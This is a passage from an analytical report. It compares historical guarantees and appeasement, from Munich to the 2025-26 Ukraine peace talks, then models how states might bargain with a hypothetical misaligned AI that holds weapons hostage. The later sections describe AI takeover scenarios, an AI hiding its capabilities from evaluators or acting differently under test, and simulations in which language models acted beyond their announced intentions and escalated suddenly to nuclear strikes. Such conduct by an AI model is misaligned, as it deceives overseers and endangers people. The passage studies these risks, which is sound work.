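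Chamberlain's legal argument, that the guarantee lapsed when Czechoslovakia broke up, was weak. It would let an aggressor cancel a guarantee by encouraging the protected state to break up, and by Chamberlain's own account Tiso had gone to Berlin the day before Slovakia declared independence. His practical case was stronger, though he hardly mentioned it. Britain could not have fought to save a country whose president had signed it away and whose army had orders to stay in barracks. But Hácha signed partly because he had no forts and nobody to help him, which was the situation the guarantee was meant to remedy.

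Czech writers have often read all this as British treachery. *In the Shadow of Munich* (Smetana 2008) objects that they automatically use "British perfidy" to explain everything Britain did after Munich, and lists the guarantee among the episodes they have distorted. Smetana is probably right that nobody planned to deceive Prague. The promise could fail anyway, because Britain still did not want to fight for Czechoslovakia in March 1939, just as it had not wanted to in September 1938.

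### The guarantee to Poland

Two days later, in Birmingham, Chamberlain asked whether this was "the last attack upon a small State" or whether others would follow. On 31 March he gave Poland the kind of promise he had refused Czechoslovakia a year before. In *Statement by the Prime Minister in the House of Commons*, Chamberlain (1939) said the government had no official confirmation of rumours that Germany was about to attack. He promised that the government would at once give Poland "all support in their power" if any action clearly threatened Polish independence and the Poles considered it vital to resist.

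This promise was far more precise than the one to Prague. It had no German or Italian co-signatory, and it let Poland decide when Britain would go to war. In March 1938 Chamberlain had objected to a commitment over Czechoslovakia because it would take that decision out of Britain's hands. In the terms of the example above, *v* had risen. Hitler had taken land with hardly any Germans in it, so Chamberlain no longer had a reason to think Hitler's aims were limited.

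Historians disagree about how far the policy had changed. *What's the context 31 March 1939 the British guarantee to Poland* (2019), by British government historians, describes a change in the public mood. After German troops moved into Czechoslovakia, it seemed clear that Hitler was determined to dominate Europe, and many people favoured rapid rearmament. Offstein's *The British Guarantee to Poland, March 31, 1939* (1966) argues that this public pressure, rather than the German threat itself, drove the guarantee. A Durham thesis, *British policy in Europe from the Munich Agreement to the Polish Guarantee*, goes further, arguing that Chamberlain never abandoned appeasement in these months and that he avoided an openly anti-German policy by choosing Poland over the Soviet Union as a partner.

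The wording gives the thesis some support, because Chamberlain promised to defend Poland's independence without mentioning its frontiers. That left room for a bargain over Danzig, the German-speaking port under League of Nations supervision that Hitler was demanding. But Britain declared war two days after Germany attacked Poland on 1 September.

Hitler does not seem to have believed the promise. On 22 August he told his commanders that their enemies were "little worms" and that he had seen them at Munich. He was trying to encourage nervous generals, so this is imperfect evidence of what he thought. When Britain turned the guarantee into a formal treaty on 25 August, he put off the invasion he had ordered for the next morning, though Mussolini's refusal to join the war also worried him. He attacked on 1 September.

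Britain kept its guarantee to Poland, but Poland still fell in about five weeks. Neither Britain nor France could reach it, and the French army barely advanced. A guarantor needs the means to affect the outcome as well as the will to fight, and Britain had lost some of those means when it gave up Czechoslovakia, whose army stood on Germany's other flank.

### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have used them without a good deal of work, but the United States and Russia both wanted them gone. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia. In return, on 5 December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum with it in Budapest. They made six promises:

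1. "to respect the Independence and Sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine";
2. to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against its territorial integrity or political independence, except in self-defence or as the United Nations Charter allows;
3. to refrain from economic coercion;
4. "to seek immediate United Nations Security Council action" to help Ukraine if it suffered an attack, or the threat of one, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
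5. not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacked them alongside a nuclear power;
6. to "consult in the event a situation arises that raises a question concerning these commitments".

None of the signatories of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum promised to defend Ukraine. The English title uses the term "security assurances", which American officials preferred because "guarantees" suggested a military commitment like NATO's, but the Ukrainian and Russian texts use words that mean "guarantees". Russia, like Germany at Munich, was the party most likely to break its promise, and it could also veto any Security Council action.

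Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea in late February 2014, and Russia annexed it on 18 March. Ukraine asked for the consultations that the sixth promise provided for. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in Paris on 5 March but would not meet his Ukrainian counterpart. The day before, Putin had suggested that if Ukraine had just had a revolution, it was a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing binding. He was excusing an invasion with much the same argument that Chamberlain had used about Czechoslovakia to excuse his own inaction.

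The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia but sent no troops. This broke none of the six promises they had made to Ukraine in the Budapest Memorandum, because none required them to defend it with force.

### Minsk and the invasion of 2022

Fighting then spread to the Donbas, the eastern industrial area made up of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, where the Ukrainian army fought separatists whom Russia armed and at times reinforced with its own troops. France and Germany helped negotiate two agreements in Minsk, in September 2014 and February 2015. The second provided for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons. It also required Ukraine to give the separatist districts a special status and hold local elections there before it recovered full control of its border with Russia. Russia signed but maintained that it was a mediator with no obligations of its own. The Russian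 side took the town of Debaltseve within a week of the second ceasefire, and no outside power had promised to respond to violations.

*Мир, который не наступил* (Купновицкая, 2026), an article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, groups Minsk with Munich among agreements that only put off the next round of war. But the two delays may have helped opposite sides. Germany probably gained more than its opponents from the year after Munich, whereas Ukraine's army was in a poor state in 2014 and by 2022 was good enough to hold Kyiv. Angela Merkel, who negotiated the Minsk agreement for Germany, said later that it had given Ukraine time to become stronger. She was defending her own record, but the fighting in 2022 supports this claim.

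Russia recognised the two separatist republics on 21 February 2022 and invaded the whole country three days later. In talks that spring, including a round in Istanbul at the end of March, the two sides worked on a treaty under which Ukraine would become neutral and several powers, Russia among them, would guarantee its security. Russia wanted the guarantors to act only if all of them agreed, which would have let it veto help against its own attack. This condition was stricter than the three-out-of-four rule of November 1938, and Ukraine refused it.

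### The American-led negotiations

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, American officials met Russian officials in Riyadh in February without Ukraine. In March the United States stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence for about a week, until Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Russia did not accept it. In August Trump met Putin in Alaska, again without Ukraine.

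In November 2025 a 28-point peace plan leaked. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff had worked it out with Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev. Ukraine had no part in drafting it, and Trump gave Kyiv about a week to respond. Kyiv and its European supporters objected to much of it, and by late December American and Ukrainian officials had cut it to 20 points and changed some of the main terms. In January 2026 Britain and France signed a declaration of intent to send troops to Ukraine after a ceasefire. Direct talks between Russia and Ukraine continued into February and then stopped for nine months.

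By October the Americans and Europeans were preparing a joint offer. NV's *U.S. and Europe draft new four-point Ukraine peace plan* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* column based on American officials, describes four parts:

- money for reconstruction;
- a promise by the United States and European countries to respond militarily to another Russian attack;
- an energy deal that might include a pipeline, with a timetable for lifting sanctions;
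- a ceasefire on the front line, which would leave Russia in control of the land it occupied.

Ukrainians and Europeans attended the talks in Miami on 9 October, but the talks ended a day early. According to NV, American officials had warned Ukraine about intelligence sharing because of its strikes on Russian refineries. A Ukrainian presidential adviser called the column "pretty good PR for the American side".

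Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. Euronews' *Ukraine-Russia peace talks enter second day with territory in focus* (2026) reported that Kyiv welcomed a change in Washington's approach but that the sides were still far apart on territory, guarantees and ceasefire terms. According to YAC News' *Russia demands talks on crippling NATO before Ukraine ceasefire* (2026), no Europeans took part, although Russia wanted to discuss pulling NATO back to its 1997 positions, before most of eastern Europe had joined. Lippold's personal newsletter, *Peace Talks or a New Map of Europe?* (2026), adds that Russia demanded all of the Donbas, including the parts it had not captured, and that the only progress was on prisoner exchanges and local truces.

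| Proposal | Who drew it up | Territory | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28-point plan, November 2025 | American and Russian envoys, without Ukraine | Ukraine leaves the rest of Donetsk region, and Washington treats Crimea and the Donbas as Russian in practice | "Reliable" guarantees, no NATO membership or troops, an army of at most 600,000 |
| 20-point draft, December 2025 | United States and Ukraine | The front line, with Donetsk unsettled | Guarantees like NATO's, an army of 800,000 |
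| Four-part package, October 2026 | United States and Europe, in talks that included Ukraine | The front line, with Russia in control of what it occupies | American and European military response to a new attack |
| Russian demands, November 2026 | Russia | All of the Donbas | No foreign troops in Ukraine, NATO back to its 1997 positions |
| Ukrainian position, November 2026 | Ukraine | The front line, without recognising annexations | American and European troops and bases in Ukraine |

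On 19 November Zelensky met European leaders and the American envoys Witkoff and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, in Berlin. At about the same time, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration on strategic stability. Kushner reported progress on guarantees, reconstruction and Ukraine's entry into the European Union, according to Укрінформ's *Кушнер заявив про прогрес у переговорах щодо гарантій безпеки для України* (2026). UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026) relayed media reports that Washington was urging Kyiv to settle by January because it feared the new Congress would give Ukraine more support.

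The European Union turned down a Russian offer of direct consultations but expected to join the next round of talks, according to *Расторгнуть контакт* (Рублев and Фенин, 2026), an article in Izvestia. *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reported that by the end of the month Zelensky was ready to stop the fighting where the armies stood, so long as Ukraine did not have to recognise Russia's annexations.

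At the start of December Kushner said Washington hoped to share its ideas with Moscow "very soon" (Vivdych (2026), *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow*). When he told senators in a closed briefing that Putin sees NATO as aimed at him, members of both parties reportedly answered, "It is!" As of 5 December there was no ceasefire or agreement. The American envoys were holding weekly meetings with Ukraine, five European governments, NATO and the EU to prepare a common position for wider talks (*Гарантії безпеки для України та «план процвітання»* (2026)).

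### Whether a new guarantee would be better

The Americans describe their offer as similar to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Article 5 obliges each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary". People believe the NATO guarantee mainly because the United States has kept troops and bases in Europe for decades.

Zelensky made this point in Berlin. He considered American and European forces and bases part of Article 5, and was not sure an offer without them could be called that. *Мир без гарантий или гарантии без мира* (Дунина, 2026), another article in Focus, reports that analysts fear a second Budapest Memorandum. They think the Americans would first consult on whether to intervene and do not expect to fight Russia themselves. Kushner said that Trump was open to the idea but that it had to serve American interests, although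 a guarantee is supposed to hold even when it conflicts with those interests.

Kushner also said he had persuaded Moscow to accept the principle of Article 5, although the Russians were sceptical. Their acceptance may mean they think the promise is worth little, since they still reject the foreign troops that would make it more believable. That refusal does not prove that Russia means to attack again, because it might object to Western bases next door in any case. But it leaves Ukraine with the kind of guarantee that has failed before.

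Ukraine's own army is a partial substitute for a guarantee, because weapons already delivered do not depend on a foreign government's later decision. The limit of 600,000 or 800,000 soldiers and the €90 billion in aid that Europe has promised therefore matter as much as the text of any guarantee. Czechoslovakia had to hand over its best defences and rely on the promised guarantee alone.

### Is it Munich again?

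Jana Černochová, a Czech member of parliament and former defence minister, thinks the danger is real. In ТСН's *У Чехії провели паралель між Україною та Мюнхеном-1938* (2026), she says the world has no right to sacrifice Ukraine or decide its future without it, and she rejects talk of giving up territory for peace. The November 2025 plan came closest to what she describes. Two larger powers drafted it, and Ukraine had a few days to answer. The land Ukraine would lose included the fortified cities of Sloviansk and Kramatorsk, which Russia had failed to take. In Fearon's terms, giving them up would sharply improve Russia's chances in the next war.

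The historian Serhii Plokhy prefers to talk about Yalta. In an interview, NV's *Ukraine should walk away from peace talks rather than legitimize capitulation* (2026), he accepts the defence that Stalin's army already held the territory, but says Roosevelt and Churchill still gave the occupation some international legitimacy. He thinks Poles have reason to see this as a betrayal, at least symbolically, because Britain made concessions at its own ally's expense. The headline's advice to walk away follows from this, because a country that cannot recover its land can still refuse to sign it away.

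A ceasefire on the front line resembles Yalta, since Russia would keep territory it already holds and most of the harm would come from recognising its control. A Ukrainian withdrawal from the rest of Donetsk resembles Munich, since Ukraine would give up defences that Russia would otherwise have to fight for.

Others reject the Munich comparison. Ukraine has a large, experienced army and has been fighting for almost five years, while Czechoslovakia gave way without a battle. Western governments cannot hand over land that Ukrainian soldiers are holding, and Ukraine has been able to reject or rewrite terms it disliked. The United States also does not face the threat of attack that Britain and France thought they faced, so although it could stop helping Ukraine, it has less need to buy peace for itself. Even in Prague, some people are tired of the analogy. Cameron dismisses claims that the Czech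 Republic is living through 1938 again, though he is writing about that country and not the peace talks.

Russia's nuclear weapons also make this case different from 1938. British ministers then greatly overestimated what German bombers could do, whereas the nuclear danger is real, and a government that refuses to fight Russia over Donetsk may be judging its interests correctly. But Western countries have armed Ukraine since 2022 without a nuclear war, so the danger does not explain why anyone should press Ukraine to give up land it still holds.

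The hardest disagreement is about Russia's aims. If Putin wants only the Donbas, Crimea and a neutral Ukraine, a settlement might last. Russia's slow progress also suggests that it could not conquer much of Europe even if it wanted to, whereas Germany overran France less than two years after Munich. But Russia's demand that NATO pull back to its 1997 positions concerns a dozen or more other countries. It made the same demand in December 2021, two months before the invasion. Russia would make this demand whether it wanted to keep NATO away for its own defence or to have weaker neighbours. The joint American, Ukrainian and European framework described in NV's *U.S., Ukraine, and Europe draft new security plan ahead of peace talks* (2026) keeps every country's right to choose its alliances, so it will at least test the demand.

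### What Ukrainians would accept

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology has asked Ukrainians about territory throughout the war. In May 2022, 82 per cent opposed giving up any land. By the early summer of 2025 this had fallen to 52 per cent, and 38 per cent would accept some losses to end the war and keep the country independent. The institute also asked about three kinds of concession separately that summer:

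| Concession | Would accept | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Russia keeps control of land it occupies, without official recognition | 43% | 48% |
| Ukraine officially recognises occupied land as Russian | 24% | 68% |
| Ukraine hands over land it still controls | 15% | 78% |

Ukrainians thus distinguished sharply between Plokhy's case and Černochová's. The surveys exclude people living under occupation, and some respondents may speak guardedly on the telephone in wartime, but these limitations alone are unlikely to explain such large differences.

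In January 2026 the institute asked about handing over the whole Donbas in return for American and European security guarantees. About 40 per cent said they would accept, and a little over half refused. The questions differed and months had passed, so we cannot attribute the whole increase from 15 per cent to the guarantees. But many of those who said yes presumably assumed that the guarantees would work.

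## Whether states threatened by an AI would give up another country

A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend and would not accept, could gain the ability to use or disable weapons, power grids and other infrastructure in several states. It could then tell their governments to stand aside while it takes what it wants from another country, and threaten to use what it controls against any state that interferes. No government has faced such a demand, so the evidence consists of the record of human bargains, some theory about how people and AI systems might bargain, and a few exercises and simulations that researchers built for other purposes.

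The AI is the aggressor in this scenario. The states it threatens would be the conceding powers if they agreed to give up another country, and that country would be the sacrificed state. Each threatened state is also a bystander, unsure whether it will be next.

### What the demand would reveal

Hitler needed Czechoslovakia to evacuate its forts and hand them over undamaged, so Britain and France had to make its government agree. The AI would ask governments only to do nothing, which is easier to grant and to deny afterwards. A government could give way by sending no help, without holding a conference or signing anything.

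Governments could also learn something about the AI from its demand. An AI that could take the country whatever anyone did would have little reason to ask, so the demand suggests that outside help could make a difference, or at least that the AI would rather avoid the fight. This is only a hint, because the AI would lose very little by asking. For a related reason, Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* limits its analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain.

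Goldstein starts from the standard bargaining model of war, in which two sides dispute a pot of resources and fighting destroys part of it. If the AI has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent of the pot, from fighting. Both sides then prefer any peaceful split that gives the AI between 40 and 60 per cent to war. The bargain can fail if they disagree about the odds. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent and people put the AI's chance at 30, each side expects 56 per cent of the pot from a war, and no split can give both that much.

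This model treats humanity as a single party, but separate governments could settle by giving up another country. If the AI would accept 40 per cent of what is at stake, and one country holds that 40 per cent, the other governments can offer that country's share and keep their own. They may therefore find peace easier to reach than humanity as a whole would, because most of them lose nothing immediately.

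### Judging what it wants

British ministers misjudged Hitler even though they could draw on his book, his five years in power, the march into the Rhineland and the annexation of Austria. An AI making its first demand would have no such record. Goldstein adds several reasons why people would struggle to estimate its strength. Test scores do not translate into odds of winning a war. Engineers often cannot tell how an AI will pursue a goal, because its methods emerge from training. An AI that behaves predictably in tests may also surprise people in a new situation.

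If states captured a copy of the AI, they could put it through thousands of trial negotiations and see which promises it broke, an advantage Chamberlain's Cabinet lacked. But the AI might behave differently if it realised it was being tested.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows why tests might also fail to measure an AI's strength. In one version of the model, people would stop developing an AI if they knew it was highly capable. Suppose the AI values continuing at 100 and evaluators catch concealment 30% of the time. It then does better to hide its ability whenever the burden of hiding is less than 70 on the same scale. If highly capable systems are rare enough, they all hide, including those that share human aims. Evaluators who caught an AI hiding its ability would therefore not know whether it shared those aims.

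An AI that has started making threats has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate what it can disable. Governments could hardly check its claims without provoking it. The AI could prove part of what it claims by shutting down one power station, but that would not show whether it could launch a missile.

In Powell's model, the decision to concede depends on the chance that the aggressor's aims are limited. A common argument is that an AI's aims usually would not be limited, because more computing power, energy and materials help with almost any open-ended goal. An AI that had taken one country's resources would therefore have a use for the next country's too. Mohseni builds part of the case on a similar premise, that the AI has "insatiable goals", but accepts that it could be false. If an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything people have, people would lose nothing when bargaining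 failed. A demand for another country's resources is evidence against that possibility, though the AI might still need only one country's data centres.

A test of an AI's aims would be harder to design than a test of Germany's in 1938. A German leader with limited aims would have lost very little by accepting Warren Fisher's supervised vote. An AI could be asked to give up the weapons it holds or accept an off-switch, but even one with limited aims might refuse, because either step would leave it exposed. Goldstein makes this point about off-switches. People and the AI would be bargaining over power itself, so whichever side accepted the other's terms would become weaker.

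### What it would gain from the country

In Fearon's terms, a concession is most dangerous when it causes a sudden jump in the aggressor's odds of winning. Goldstein expects such jumps as AI systems improve, because systems trained with more data and computing power have sometimes gained abilities suddenly, and because AI systems may increasingly do the work of improving AI.

How much a concession strengthened the AI would therefore depend heavily on what it asked for. Empty land with no power supply might add little. A large group of data centres could run more copies of it within hours, while a chip factory would help more slowly because it needs materials, spare parts and skilled staff. Germany took months to turn Czech tanks into working divisions, but a government that agreed to give up another country's data centres might not have that long to change its mind.

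Goldstein suggests that people might one day choose to give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, to limit war. Human enemies often stop at a river, a coastline or an old frontier because both sides can recognise it as a stopping place. An AI spread across the world's networks has no obvious equivalent, and its data centres may be inside human cities. A territory would give the two sides a border that could serve this purpose.

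This proposal differs from the scenario because Antarctica has no permanent population to sacrifice and people would offer it before anyone threatened them. A territory's border would restrain nobody unless the AI valued the territory and people could threaten it. But enough power plants and computers to make the AI value the territory would also make the AI stronger.

### What could hold it to a promise

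The AI would presumably promise to leave the other states alone. Mohseni examines what might make such a promise hold, using a model in which people and an AI divide a stock of resources. The AI might keep its promise because it needs something people supply, because people could damage it if bargaining failed, or because it cares about them. The first two sources of leverage add together, and an AI that does not care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if the total exceeds the share of resources they need.

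As an invented example, suppose people need a quarter of all resources, which is also enough to keep their workers and institutions going. Without their cooperation the AI would lose 20 per cent of its output, and they could destroy another 10 per cent in a conflict. This gives them leverage of 30 per cent, so the AI does better by leaving them a quarter. Now suppose they let it take over a country with chip factories and power stations. The remaining states' cooperation is then worth only 5 per cent of the AI's output, and they can destroy only another 5 per cent. Their leverage falls to 10 per cent, which is too little to protect a quarter. A concession could therefore remove the AI's reason for keeping the promise it made in exchange.

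If the AI cares about people, it may keep its word without being forced to. But as it becomes able to do more with each unit of resources, it gives up more by leaving any to people. If its goals are insatiable, it would eventually have to share people's aims almost completely to keep its word voluntarily. An AI that threatens to turn a country's weapons on its inhabitants probably doesn't care about people that much.

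Mohseni's model also shows why both sides might be worse off without a binding promise. Suppose the present arrangement is worth 50 to people and 50 to the AI. A more capable AI would raise the total to 160, but it would then be strong enough to leave people only 30. People would therefore do better to stop its development, even though both sides would prefer a split of 60 and 100. A promise to leave people 60 would solve the problem if somebody could enforce it later, so Mohseni recommends building such commitments while people can still halt the AI. In the scenario here, the AI already holds their weapons, and most of that opportunity has gone.

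The AI might keep its word to protect its reputation. If it planned to make the same demand elsewhere, it would want governments to see that the first group of states had come to no harm. Those states would be safer for a while, but the AI's restraint would not show that its aims were limited, because an aggressor with unlimited aims would have the same reason to keep its early promises.

### How rival states might reason

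The threatened states would also be watching one another. Each might hope to be spared, and some might offer the AI electricity, repairs or chips in return for safety. Mohseni finds that suppliers gain little from such offers if the AI can get the same thing elsewhere, because competing groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no agreement. Suppliers keep their leverage if they jointly control something essential, so governments that bargained separately could lose that leverage.

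In the model of Che and colleagues, a bystander stays out as long as its chance of being next, φ, is no greater than κ = *p*₂ + *d*/ℓ. Here *p*₂ is the aggressor's chance of defeating a joint defence, and *d*/ℓ is the loss from fighting relative to the loss from conquest. If *p*₂ is 0.2 and *d*/ℓ is 0.4, κ is 0.6.

By holding weapons hostage, the AI increases the harm a state would suffer by resisting. If *d*/ℓ rises from 0.4 to 0.7, κ rises to 0.9, and a state should stand aside even if it puts its chance of being next at 85 per cent. But conquest by an AI might be worse than conquest by another state. If ℓ doubles while *d* stays at its higher level, *d*/ℓ falls to 0.35 and κ to 0.55, so states become slightly more willing to resist than they would be against an ordinary aggressor.

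The table shows this in absolute terms. It assumes that the original loss from conquest is 10 and that the bystander has a 60 per cent chance of being next, except in the last column, where the chance is 78 per cent.

| Situation | Expected loss from joining | Expected loss from staying out at 60% | κ | Choice at 60% | Choice at 78% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aggressor (*d* = 4, ℓ = 10) | 6 | 6 | 0.60 | Stays out, but only just | Joins |
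| AI holds weapons hostage (*d* = 7, ℓ = 10) | 9 | 6 | 0.90 | Stays out | Stays out |
| The same, with conquest twice as bad (*d* = 7, ℓ = 20) | 11 | 12 | 0.55 | Joins | Joins |

An AI that understood this would make fighting look terrible and conquest look mild. It might promise that people in the sacrificed country could keep their homes and their government. If it could raise *d*/ℓ above 0.8, κ would exceed 1, and a state would give way even if it was certain to be next, so the AI would no longer need to leave anyone in doubt about its plans.

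The 78 per cent figure comes from another part of Che and colleagues' theory, on how closely the aggressor's interests in different countries are linked. At an attack cost of 0.25, the bystander's chance of being next is 60 per cent if the value the aggressor places on one country is unrelated to the value it places on the other. The figure rises to 78 per cent if there is an even chance that the aggressor values both for the same reason and by the same amount.

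Hitler's pretext about the Sudeten Germans applied only to Czechoslovakia. An AI that wanted computing power and electricity would want something most rich countries have, so an attack on one should alarm the others more. The AI could reduce that alarm by giving a reason that applied to only one place, such as a rare mineral found there or a laboratory that was trying to shut it down.

Distance would also reassure states less than it reassured the United States after Saigon fell. Goldstein points out that an army usually loses strength the further it gets from home, whereas an AI acting through networks might not. A government on another continent could not assume that the next demand would be made of a closer country.

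The formula leaves out several problems that would matter in practice. It assumes that everyone knows how much an aggressor would lose by attacking, and that a bystander can see the first country fighting before it chooses. An AI that controlled communications could hide the fighting, or tell each government that all the others had already agreed. The percentages also assume that every pair of values is equally likely, and nobody would know what to assume instead for an AI with no track record.

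### The case for giving way

A government's first duty is to its own people, and refusing might kill millions of them. If the AI could launch missiles or keep the electricity off through a winter, refusing would do immediate harm, while the harm from conceding would be uncertain and might come much later. British ministers overestimated what German bombers could do, but an AI might threaten a state with the state's own weapons, and officials would know exactly what those could destroy.

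Resistance might also fail to save the other country. Where data centres stand in cities, an attack on the AI could kill the people it was meant to rescue. Governments could instead bargain for time to evacuate residents, and let the AI have the machines and buildings. That would be a serious loss, but many people would accept it to avoid nuclear war.

The best argument for conceding may be that it gains time. The AI's hold over weapons might depend on flaws that engineers could repair or network connections they could cut, in which case it would be strongest on the day it made its demand. In Powell's model, a state that expects war to become less damaging to it should concede, whatever it thinks of the aggressor's aims. The year after Munich probably helped Germany more than its opponents, but a few weeks might help people more than they would help an AI that had been surprised by their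 preparations.

The states might not be able to use the delay safely to repair the weapons, because the AI would probably be watching. If it treated the repairs as a breach of the bargain, they would risk the attack they had conceded to avoid.

### The case for refusing

If the AI wanted computing power, supplying it would be the concession most likely to leave the states unable to refuse the AI's next demand. They would also lose the sacrificed country's engineers, factories and armed forces, as Britain and France lost Czechoslovakia's army.

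Conquest by an AI might also be permanent. States that Germany defeated could hope others would rescue them, and most recovered within a few years. If every state fell to the same AI, no outside power would remain to liberate them. A small chance of an irreversible loss might justify accepting a larger risk now.

The threat might also be partly a bluff, because an AI that still relied on human power stations and repair crews would harm itself by destroying them. The states would then have their best chance of resisting before they gave it a country that could replace those things. The AI's dependence would make total destruction less likely, but refusing would still be dangerous because the AI could carry out smaller threats, such as shutting hospitals or launching a missile at a city it did not need.

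States could strengthen their position by deciding in advance to defend weaker countries. Goldstein suggests that the international community might credibly commit to intervene against an AI revolution in a weak state. This is the closest any of these works comes to a guarantee for a third country, and like other guarantees it might fail when governments had to act on it. The commitment would be more believable if governments also stationed technical teams in vulnerable countries and kept their most dangerous weapons off any network the AI could reach.

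Which case is stronger depends mainly on whether delay would help people more than it would help the AI. If the AI's demand included large amounts of computing power, delay would probably not help people more, unless engineers already had a good idea of how to free the hostage weapons.

### What officials did in exercises

No exercise or simulation in this evidence asked participants whether to sacrifice a third country. The closest in subject is the Robot Insurgency exercise, which the research organisation RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that 50 participants, in groups of 11 to 14, played senior officials advising the American president. Seven were current or former government principals, ten were current or former staff, and the rest were analysts.

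The two-hour scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, investigators found that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through systems worldwide, and had begun taking over factories.

The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to secure networks. They recognised that the United States could hardly do both. This is a practical version of the problem in Che and colleagues' model, because states can't unite against an aggressor if they blame each other for its attacks. An AI that made its first attack look like a rival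 government's work might divide them before it demanded anything.

Once they knew an AI was responsible, all four groups looked for ways to attack it. Their ideas ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. All four also considered international cooperation vital and wanted a private channel to China. They also asked for ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis. This concern was reasonable, since Poland and Hungary used the 1938 crisis to take territory from Czechoslovakia.

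These results give some support to the view that officials would resist. But the AI in the exercise had no known motives and did not communicate, so participants were never tempted by an offer of safety in exchange for standing aside. They wanted to understand its intentions partly so they could talk to it. All of them played Americans, so nobody had to decide on behalf of China or a small country whether to trust Washington.

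RAND designed the exercise to find gaps in preparation, and participants found several. They wanted backup systems for essential services, a way to shut down particular machines, and the ability to analyse an AI quickly. In one run, they pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised normal communications. Without secure lines, governments that wanted to resist together might be unable to tell each other.

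*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival company released an equally capable model with few safeguards, in a form anyone could download and run. The AI had no aims of its own and made no demands, so the sessions provide evidence about how governments organise themselves in an AI crisis, but little about appeasement.

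Some of the difficulties would carry over. Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries, and they found international negotiations too slow for the crisis. A country under attack by an AI could lose a lot while its neighbours settled these questions, even if none of them had decided to abandon it.

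The government in the exercise had also funded and promoted FlowGPT's developer, so it could not act against the company without admitting its own failure and damaging an industry it valued. In the AI scenario, the state where the misaligned system originated might have similar reasons to play down the threat, and it might also know the most about how to stop the system.

### What language models did in simulated crises

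In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put language models on both sides of simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional states in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

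Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to where they had been before the crisis, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats seldom worked. Payne could observe the opponent's response to 268 nuclear-level moves, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

The rules gave the models little reason to concede, so the results don't show that governments advised by such models would never sacrifice another country. Whoever took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession could not buy a promise or satisfy a limited demand. In several scenarios, the players were also told that backing down would bring disaster. In one, three allies were watching, and appearing weak would drive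 other partners to the rival's side. The allies only watched, and neither side could offer one of them to the other. Payne leaves crises with more than two parties to future work.

The games are better evidence of how an AI might behave as the aggressor. When the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels of escalation it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases, and at high levels in 60 per cent. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and won none of them against the other models. With a deadline, it won three-quarters of its games, sometimes by sudden nuclear escalation. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then chose several nuclear strikes on the last turn. A randomly generated accident turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit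 of not carrying out threats.

A government should therefore be careful about trusting an AI because it has kept small promises, since that record may not show what it will do when the stakes rise or time runs short. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the sample was small, the models were playing assigned characters, and newer models have replaced all three. The games also pitted models against one another, so they did not test whether a human leader would have noticed the change sooner.

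### The US–China incident channel

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a line of communication for incidents. This was a small step towards the private channel that RAND's participants had wanted. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. The American text refers to "SI incidents", after "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text to "AI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives November as the date of the next round of the dialogue. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

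The passages quoted from the two announcements do not define an incident, name who will answer, or set a deadline for responding. The leaders also described the danger differently during the visit. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control.

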